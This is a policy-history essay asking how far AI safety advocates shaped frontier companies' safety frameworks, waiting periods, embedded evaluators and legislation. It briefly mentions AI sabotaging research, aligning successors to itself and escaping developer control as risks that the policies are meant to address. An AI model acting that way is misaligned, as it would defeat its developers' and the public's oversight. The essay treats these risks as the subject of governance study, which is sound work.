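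Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + d(n − 1), where d is the correlation between cases in the same group. If d were 0.5 for METR's 12 policies (again an invented figure), they would contain about as much information as two independent policies.

Copying also makes unrelated features appear together. According to *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, two independent cultural traits are likely to correlate much more strongly if they spread geographically than if they change at random. A company that uses a rival's policy as a template will copy its structure and wording along with the one rule it wanted. An observer might then find half a dozen similarities with an advocate's document, even though the company made only one choice.

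Amodei wants companies to copy each other's responsible practices, and in his November essay he describes how Anthropic encourages this. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a rival could adopt an advocate's idea mainly because it was losing candidates to Anthropic.

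Sociologists have studied this kind of convergence since at least the 1970s. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as the people running them try to change them. They identify coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

AI companies have faced a fair amount of coercive pressure, mostly from governments. METR notes that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and that four more have joined since. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework covering the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define risk tiers by capability. A company that published thresholds in 2026 may simply have been obeying the law. Government pressure may soon extend to embedded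 evaluators, because the White House has recommended similar steps, and a company that admits evaluators next year might be responding more to the White House than to METR.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know how to solve a problem copies one that seems to be managing. AI companies face this uncertainty because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk from a frontier model. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who have similar training, read the same papers and move between the same few companies bring similar ideas of good practice with them.

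These pressures and the advocates' influence can both help explain the same policy. Suppose METR suggested thresholds to the first company that adopted them, other companies copied that company, and California then wrote the practice into law. If the last company adopted thresholds only to comply, an engineer there might never have heard of METR, but METR would still have helped cause the company's policy. To establish this, we would need good evidence about the first company. Later adopters would add hardly any evidence, however many there were.

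### Influence without resemblance

If finding a feature makes influence more likely, failing to find it must make influence less likely, though sometimes only slightly. In the invented example, the 45-day rule would be missing from 70% of influenced plans and 98% of uninfluenced ones, so its absence would lower the probability of influence only from 33% to 26%. Outside testing would be missing from 10% of influenced plans and 40% of uninfluenced ones, so its absence would lower the probability from 33% to 11%. Unusual details are therefore good evidence when present and poor evidence when absent, and for generic details it is nearly the reverse.

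Often the feature is there in a weaker form. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. It estimates that a 60-day wait, the shorter end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but it would have to become much longer to cause the delay of a year or two that he hopes for.

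Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car in fog from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. The length of the wait is little evidence of where the idea came from, though he may well be right that it is inadequate. If Anthropic learned about waiting periods from an advocate, the advocate influenced it, even though they got much less than they wanted.

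A company can also adopt a proposal on paper and ignore it in practice, which sociologists call decoupling. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that organisations conform to widely shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, whether or not this helps their work. Advocates could therefore strongly influence a company's published policy but have almost no influence on its engineers. A researcher who compared only documents would overestimate the advocates' influence, while one who looked only at conduct might miss it.

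Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, complained that decades of research on why organisations become alike had overlooked how they grow apart. This can happen when a company defines its position against a proposal. In his September essay, Amodei links to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter when he rejects the idea of a pause that year. He seems to have used the letter as a contrast to his own plan. A demand for a complete pause may also have helped him by making a slowdown look moderate. In either case, the institute would have affected what he wrote without persuading him to support its proposal.

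Opposition of this kind can even make a match evidence against influence. Sober and Steel's result, that similarity favours common ancestry, assumes that a trait in the ancestor changes the probability of that trait in the same direction for both descendants. If a company had read the advocates and was trying not to sound like them, their wording would be less likely to appear in its plans than if it had never read them. The companies had some reason to avoid sounding like the advocates in 2026, when the administration was attacking effective altruism by name. Amodei writes "waiting period" where the AI Futures Project writes "deployment lag", perhaps for this reason or perhaps just because it is plainer English.

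If a critic treats a matching plan as proof of influence, a weaker plan as diluted influence and an opposite plan as a reaction to influence, no plan could count against the claim. Dilution and opposition are reasonable explanations only when something besides the plan's content connects the company to the proposal, as the link in Amodei's essay connects him to the 2023 letter.

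## Tracing four company positions to their sources

Some company positions have written evidence of their sources, such as a draft with a reviewer's comments, an acknowledgement or a link. Of the four positions traced here, the evidence is clearest for a plan that OpenAI published in 2023 and weakest for the waiting period that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

### OpenAI's 2023 plan

On February 24, 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which Sam Altman explained how the company planned to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI generally smarter than humans. Altman thanked ten people for reviewing drafts. Four of them were well known for their work on AI risk: Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Nate Soares and Allan Dafoe, who had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and then moved to DeepMind. The others included two OpenAI directors, two Microsoft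 executives and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

MIRI had been asking companies for documents of this kind. In December 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, writing on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans, as OpenAI had done that August when it set out its approach to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for publishing it. The challenge can't have given OpenAI the idea of publishing a plan, because OpenAI had already published one, but it may have encouraged Altman to show the next one to Soares.

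Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and the final wording, leaving out some of the draft at Altman's request. This gives us a rare chance to compare the changes an advocate requested with what the company then did.

The clearest change concerns the balance between safety and capabilities. In the draft, Altman argued that the two often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Soares replied that capabilities had run far ahead of alignment, and that if developers kept the current ratio between them, or even improved it slightly, "we die". In the final version, OpenAI added a sentence to the end of the same passage, saying it is important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". Soares very probably prompted this addition, since it uses his word "ratio" and appears exactly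 where he had objected. But OpenAI did not say how far the ratio should rise, or what it would give up to raise it.

Altman had also written that OpenAI needed to release weaker systems first to "avoid" a situation where people have only one chance to get AGI right. Soares did not think that releasing weak systems would help with the problems he expected. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" but kept the policy of releasing systems gradually.

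OpenAI also deleted a sentence that referred back to its August 2022 approach to alignment. Soares had commented that the approach basically would not work unless the early AI systems were already very aligned. The published plan still includes using AI to come up with better alignment techniques in the longer term, which is much the same approach, so the deletion does not show that he persuaded OpenAI.

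Soares concluded that Altman had cut or rephrased sentences to make the text acceptable to people with other views, sometimes including Soares's own. He did not think Altman had engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind about the important disagreements. The two texts mostly support this view, though Soares might be expected to hold it, as a critic whose main advice Altman had turned down. For example, Soares strongly objected to sharing access to early AGI widely, which he compared to putting a nuclear bomb in every household, but Altman left his sentence about it unchanged.

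The draft had ten reviewers, so some of the changes that suited Soares may have come from someone else. Altman also rewrote passages that Soares had approved. Soares agreed with the draft that "we" have to figure out how to get AGI right, but the final version says that "society and the developers of AGI" have to. Another reviewer or Altman himself must have wanted that change. The sentence about the ratio is the hardest to attribute to anyone other than Soares.

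The advocates also borrowed from OpenAI's plan. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute quoted this passage in its open letter and added, "We agree. That point is now." If a later OpenAI plan also mentions such a limit, OpenAI may be repeating itself rather than following the letter.

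In this case, advocates influenced the wording of OpenAI's plan, but there is little sign they influenced its strategy. They had about as much access as outsiders can hope for. Altman invited their criticism before publication, and at least one of them gave it in detail.

### Frontier safety policies

In the same plan, OpenAI called for public standards about when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Seven months later, Anthropic became the first company to publish rules of roughly this kind for itself.

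Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic published first. Its policy came out on September 19, 2023. ARC Evals, the team at Christiano's research centre that later became METR, published its own explanation of responsible scaling policies a week later. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with testing models for the ability to act autonomously. This acknowledgement is better evidence than a routine list of thanks, because Anthropic was presenting the policy as an example for the industry and so had some reason to keep the credit for itself.

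ARC Evals wanted developers to state which capabilities they could handle safely with their present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those safeguards improved. Anthropic's policy follows this design. The company organised its rules into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

The companies had already worked on some of the ideas behind responsible scaling policies. In May 2023, researchers led by DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Christiano's centre. The paper recommended that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer could follow that advice and still decide case by case, perhaps after spending a lot of money on the model. Under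 a responsible scaling policy, it has to say beforehand what it will do if a test finds dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's playbook, published that June, contained a similar idea. He spent part of the year on leave from Open Philanthropy to work on safety standards.

Without ARC Evals, Anthropic would probably still have tested its models for dangerous capabilities, since its own staff had helped make the case for doing so. But it might well not have published a conditional promise to pause in September 2023. This is the strongest of the four cases for influence on a company's decisions, because Anthropic named its source.

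ARC Evals influenced the other companies less directly. In October 2023, OpenAI said it was writing a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It said it preferred this name to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. OpenAI must have known of the idea to reject the name, so it was responding to Anthropic, ARC Evals or both. It published the result in December as the Preparedness Framework.

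Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including on "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before companies promised such policies at the Seoul summit. It could draw on two rivals' documents, and two governments were waiting for it to publish its own. ARC Evals had helped start the practice of writing such policies, but by then Google DeepMind would probably have written one even if its staff had never spoken to anyone at ARC Evals.

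ARC Evals gained this influence not by campaigning but by testing models for companies, including GPT-4 before its release, and by offering them a design they could adopt without stopping work. Soares made a much bigger request in his comments on a draft: he wanted OpenAI to accept that its whole approach was likely to fail.

### The phrase "pacing the frontier"

When Amodei named his goal in September 2026, he linked the words "pacing the frontier" to the employees' letter. The phrase clearly came from the letter, but it is still unclear whether the policy did too.

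Amodei's plan mostly did not follow the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for an international effort to develop pacing tools on the grounds that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Amodei wrote that developers must slow down, and his plan began with embedded evaluators, which the statement does not mention. His third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, is the closest to what the statement asked for.

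The order of Amodei's steps more closely matches a comment by one signatory, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Amodei's plan also puts voluntary steps first, and he may have read the comment. But a chief executive can make promises for his own company and can't pass laws, so Amodei would probably have started there anyway.

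Amodei was quoting a letter that he and many of his own employees had already signed, so the phrase was not entirely an outsider's either. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the first names on the letter. The two nonprofits supported it, but that doesn't show who chose the words.

Other people used the same phrase for quite different policies. A week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed, either in one country or internationally. The project then set out four options:

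- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for other uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish
- a rule that companies may only use older or less capable models for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate

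Amodei's September plan contains none of these in recognisable form. Its second step includes limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", but he did not specify how to impose them. In September he took that phrase from the letter but no policy from the August post, though he could have taken both.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, however, have a close match in the August post. The AI Futures Project wanted auditors to work inside the companies with extensive access, "acting like privileged internal employees", and in places called them "embedded auditors". It recommended that companies negotiate agreements with possible auditors before any law required them. Five weeks later, Amodei promised "employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, is a possible link between the two documents, because the project thanked him for feedback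 on its post.

The post also contains the best reason to doubt that Amodei got the idea from it. It lists employee-level access to company systems as one kind of access an auditor might have, and adds that METR had already had something similar at Anthropic. So the post was partly describing an arrangement that Anthropic had already tried, and both documents could have drawn on that arrangement.

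METR had also argued for this kind of access. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objected to treating a model as safe until its release. Before then, a company's own staff might misuse a powerful model, the model might act against their intentions, or a thief might steal its weights. METR therefore wanted evaluations earlier in development and more transparency throughout. Outsiders who can only test a finished model can't do much about these dangers, so anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to let evaluators in sooner.

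Amodei gave a different precedent, the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work full time at the largest banks, and nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s. A chief executive looking for a way to verify safety promises could easily have thought of these examples without an advocate's help. He could also have settled on METR first and looked for a respectable precedent afterwards.

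The evaluators' duties are more informative than Amodei's comparison. Bank examiners act for a government that can punish the bank. The AI Futures Project's auditors would enforce legal limits, for example by checking how much computing power a company spent on research. Anthropic's evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well aligned its models are, but they have no power to stop anything. Their role is much closer to METR's existing work at Anthropic than to that of bank examiners or the AI Futures Project's auditors.

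METR probably influenced this commitment. It had argued for earlier scrutiny since at least January 2025, it had already worked inside Anthropic with an employee's level of access, and it appears by name in the essay. The link is less certain than for the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Amodei mentioned METR as a candidate for the job but did not say that METR had suggested creating it. The AI Futures Project may have helped make the idea familiar, but nothing in Anthropic's version had to come from the project's post.

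### The waiting period

In November Amodei wanted a rule that would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, while allowing the uses of AI that companies have relied on for years. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls a waiting period "a promising proposal" for making this distinction. The wording suggests that somebody had already proposed the idea, but he does not name anyone there. In a later sentence, which Häggström quotes, Amodei describes Anthropic's 14-day experiment as a wait "of the type we proposed in the previous section". That could refer to his own recommendation a few paragraphs earlier.

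Lifland replied the next day, calling the idea promising and linking to two earlier discussions of it by the AI Futures Project. He did not say that Amodei had taken it from them. He would have had good reason to say so if he had known it, but he may not have known either way.

Several people had published similar rules by then. The AI Futures Project's version was the third option in its August post. On November 11, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a waiting period before a company could use a new model internally, and described it as one way to carry out the project's idea. On November 24, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* argued that companies should do their research only with models they had already released.

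| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Length of the wait | What the company can't do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | Use the model for AI research |
| November 11 | annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing |
| November 24 | Brinton | Until public release | Use the model for internal research |
| November 30 | Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Use the model to improve future models |
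| November 30 | Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model to improve future models |

Amodei's rule blocks almost the same activity as the AI Futures Project's, but for a much shorter time. The project gave several reasons for liking the rule. It would delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The public would probably get to use new models before companies used them for research. And people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow progress only a little. Even so, the project seemed undecided about it in August. Further down the same post, it lists a minimum age for models among the proposals it had left out of its recommendations and evaluated in less depth.

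Annawang's version is closer on length and timing. In both plans the law sets a minimum number of days, the wait can grow later, and it applies only to models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. But annawang would bar nearly all internal use so that people had time to test the model, while Amodei would bar only research on more capable models. Annawang's waiting period would also begin when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The post appeared 19 days before Amodei's essay, which is not long for Anthropic to find the proposal, agree to follow it and build a legislative plan around it. Anthropic may well have been discussing waiting periods already.

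There is some evidence that it was. On November 17, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) recommended limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would log how they use their chips, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and have an auditor check them. In the paper's illustration, the share used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. The paper discussed deployment lags only in a supplement. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, then argued publicly that blocking internal deployment, mostly as part of a system based on assessing each model's risks, was a better way to pace AI than reallocating computing power.

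*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) replied to Hubinger on November 24. It judged caps on computing power to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and favoured using both if that was politically feasible. If one proved much more feasible than the other, it recommended that advocates push for that one. Six days later, Amodei proposed a waiting period and capability thresholds, but no cap on computing power.

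So Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was arguing with the advocates about this choice in the week before the essay, and Amodei sided with him. People at Anthropic certainly knew about deployment lags. But Hubinger could have reached his view without the AI Futures Project, and the two had been exchanging ideas for months. In August the project credited Hubinger with inspiring its proposed minimum for safety research.

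The choice also suited Anthropic commercially. A company that cut its capabilities research as steeply as in Dean and Larsen's illustration would have to reorganise most of its work, whereas a 14-day wait would cause very little disruption. If Anthropic chose from options that advocates had helped to write, it chose one of the less disruptive ones and adopted it in a limited form.

The idea also had precedents, since fixed periods for testing a model were common before anyone proposed a wait for internal research. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's July 2025 code of practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The AEF-1 standard gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. None of these examples required anyone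 to stop using the model for research in the meantime, but they made a wait of a few weeks look normal.

METR's January 2025 post supplied the other half of the idea, that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. By early July 2026, the AI Futures Project had combined the two halves in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on its secondary blog. The post warned against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use, and cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos as one example. Brinton later estimated from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models had been about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September. An Anthropic employee who wanted to answer this criticism might naturally have thought of a waiting period.

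The AI Futures Project could therefore have influenced the waiting period through its August post, its criticism of how Anthropic handled Mythos, or the argument with Hubinger. More likely than not, at least one of these made some difference, since the project had been writing about the idea for months and at least one Anthropic researcher was following its work closely. But Anthropic did not credit the project, Lifland did not claim credit, and the numbers don't match. The evidence of influence is much weaker than for the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though the two rules resemble each other about as closely as Anthropic's policy resembles ARC Evals's description.

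## What companies did when advocates' proposals were costly

A company that believes in outside testing will say so, but so will most companies that only want good publicity. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a convinced company would say this with probability 0.95 and an unconvinced one with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the statement is very weak evidence of conviction. Turning down a large contract because a model isn't safe enough is much stronger evidence. If a convinced company would do that with probability 0.3 and an unconvinced one with probability 0.03, the ratio is 10. The economist Michael Spence applied similar reasoning to education in 1973. A degree can show employers that a candidate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get.

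A costly choice is evidence of what a company believes, but much weaker evidence of where the belief came from. Amodei might give up revenue because of a belief he got from advocates, or because of one he formed by watching his own company's models. Costly choices are therefore more useful for testing the commercial explanation than for distinguishing advocates' influence from shared evidence.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, listed things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its mission, and Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost it money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews both lists. Amodei's list includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, holding back Mythos, a clash with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks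 circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Most of the items are poor tests of whether Anthropic follows the advocates. None of the advocates' plans included a dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei also lists Anthropic's support for export controls, but those mainly hurt chipmakers and Chinese competitors. Better tests are cases where advocates asked for something specific and the company stood to lose by agreeing.

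### State bills

Advocates helped write California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Encode and the political arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. An early version would also have let the state sue a developer over poor safety practices before anyone had been hurt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules.

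Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and asked them to remove a proposed state regulator and most of the power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's changes in August, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei gave his account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) translates into Chinese. He says Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of these companies hated the bill. For several weeks he spent hours a day on it while running a company of 500 people. He drafted alternative versions himself and tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks this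 nearly worked, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. One investor made what Amodei calls mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

If the veto was as likely as Amodei says, Anthropic took little legal risk by supporting the bill. But its support angered an investor and the rest of the industry, which a company interested only in profit would probably have avoided. The episode is therefore decent evidence of conviction, although that evidence rests heavily on Amodei's own account.

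The amendments are harder to interpret. They removed some of the provisions that could have cost Anthropic most, which fits the commercial explanation. But Amodei also thought that nobody yet knew which safety requirements mattered, and someone who believed that would want a law that punished harm and let developers choose their methods. Still, advocates brought Anthropic to the negotiation by proposing the bill.

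New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark said Anthropic had no official position, but criticised the bill as too broad and warned that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, answered that he had designed it to exclude small companies. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that cut the fines and brought it closer to California's SB 53, which Anthropic already supported. Anthropic welcomed the result and later took some credit for it.

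By then, supporting the act required little more of Anthropic, because it already had to meet similar requirements in California. Clark's earlier objection on behalf of small companies doesn't fit the regulatory capture charge well, since a company trying to burden its small rivals has no reason to defend them. But a large company that wants a weaker bill has an obvious reason to talk about small ones. OpenAI also welcomed the signed act, while its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against the act's other sponsor, Alex Bores.

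Amodei rejects the complaint that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53. According to 凤凰网科技, he says Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, but legislators weakened the bill to keep at least one other large company neutral. He adds that Anthropic has since promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

A Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over it. All three companies have seen much the same evidence about AI's dangers, and their leaders all endorsed slower development in September, so the evidence doesn't easily explain the split. Anthropic may believe more strongly in outside evaluation. But the law would also probably change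 less for Anthropic than for its rivals, because it already has evaluators working inside the company. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to see how the companies respond to a rule that would require as much change from Anthropic as from the others.

### The leaked federal bill

A government power to block dangerous models is one such rule. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms, which differ a good deal from the principles Amodei published six weeks later.

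| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests the models** | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license |
| **When the government can block a model** | When it convinces a federal court of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | When releasing, training or internally using the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, subject to a well-defined administrative process |
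| **What happens to state laws** | Federal law overrides some of them, including rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law is mainly a floor, and states can go further in most areas |

The draft also covered only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

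Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker. FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Calvin pointed out that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

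Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's proposal to override state laws on frontier AI was not unusual, since FRONTIER would do the same. But Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the next two months. At first a spokesperson said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it put the company's June proposals into legal language because congressional offices wanted to see what a bill might look like. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left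 out Amodei's ideas about pacing because they were too new, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

In December Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic had made a partial text look like a complete bill, and the part on state laws was too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law.

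He defended the use of courts. In his experience, an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to follow a disciplined process, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. His argument has some merit, and a court could be part of the "well-defined administrative process" in his November principles. But the argument doesn't explain why the judge should weigh only the harms of blocking a model. Mowshowitz objects that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

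Mowshowitz thinks the draft shows a company "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than concerned about enforcing rules on the whole industry. Anthropic had reason to be afraid, after the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on its models in June. This is good evidence for the commercial explanation, but not for regulatory capture. A company trying to price out startups would want expensive, licensed audits, and Anthropic's draft would have made audits cheap for everyone. The draft might not have prevented another order like the one in June, since Cimino said it would not have changed export controls or national security powers.

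Shared evidence does not explain the draft well. Anthropic was circulating it after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei had already said the attack had changed his mind, yet the draft was weaker than a bill Congress had received in July. Anthropic can reply that it was only writing down its June proposals, but it did not have to circulate them in the autumn.

The events that followed are some of the better evidence for advocates' influence. Advocates objected to unlicensed evaluators and to overriding state laws. Within four days Anthropic promised to change its position on state laws, and by the end of November Amodei had taken a position close to the advocates' on both issues. Some of this might have happened anyway. Cimino said that Anthropic had wanted only narrow limits on state laws since 2024, and its staff were already turning the September essay into policy. Anthropic was also about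 to sell shares to the public, which made a quarrel with its usual supporters inconvenient, so the advocates may have succeeded partly because their objections made the old position harder to keep.

Amodei went further than the immediate criticism required. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. A company as large as Anthropic could lose a lot of money under that principle. Anthropic's support will be better evidence of conviction if it continues when a bill has a realistic chance of passing.

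### Promises that companies weakened

A voluntary promise requires little of a company until the company has to keep it. The pause Anthropic had promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the part of the policy closest to what ARC Evals had wanted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the pause covered deployment as well as development.

Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. The third major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it had made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would agree about the risks by then, but it had not. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy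 pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's main argument, that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. In October Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The reversal is the strongest evidence in this record for the commercial explanation. If Anthropic had been responding only to evidence of danger, its promises should have become stricter as its models became more capable. Instead, it dropped this promise less than two months before announcing a model it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may still be right, but the company could have used it in 2023, when it made the promise. The main difference by 2026 was that the company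 had much more to lose by pausing.

The case is more complicated as evidence of advocates' influence. They persuaded Anthropic to adopt a promise, which it kept on paper for more than two years and then abandoned as competition increased. But Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic, had also wanted a careful laboratory near the front, and that aim is hard to combine with pausing alone. One advocate's idea might therefore have helped to remove another's. Critics did get outside reviews in return. In October, METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

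Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to a model, it narrowed the range of insiders that its security at that level had to stop. Some early backers also thought it had promised not to push the frontier forward, an impression Dustin Moskovitz got from talking to Amodei. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' models. Some employees have since said holding back was a priority at the time but never a commitment. Whichever account is right, Anthropic stopped doing what Karnofsky had recommended once it had a model good enough to lead the market.

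OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including AI that is very good at persuading people. The revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage rules and its instructions for how models should behave. The revision also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, who now helps lead Guidelight, noticed that OpenAI also no longer generally required safety tests on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, and that it had left this change out of its summary.

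So both companies weakened their policies partly because of what competitors might do. This reason could be a commercial excuse, but a sincere company would say the same if it believed that a pause by one developer achieves nothing. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if a company had both a large lead and a serious safety problem, because it could then pause without falling behind.

### Slowing down

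Anthropic came closest to that situation in November 2026, with a six-week training delay that runs until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

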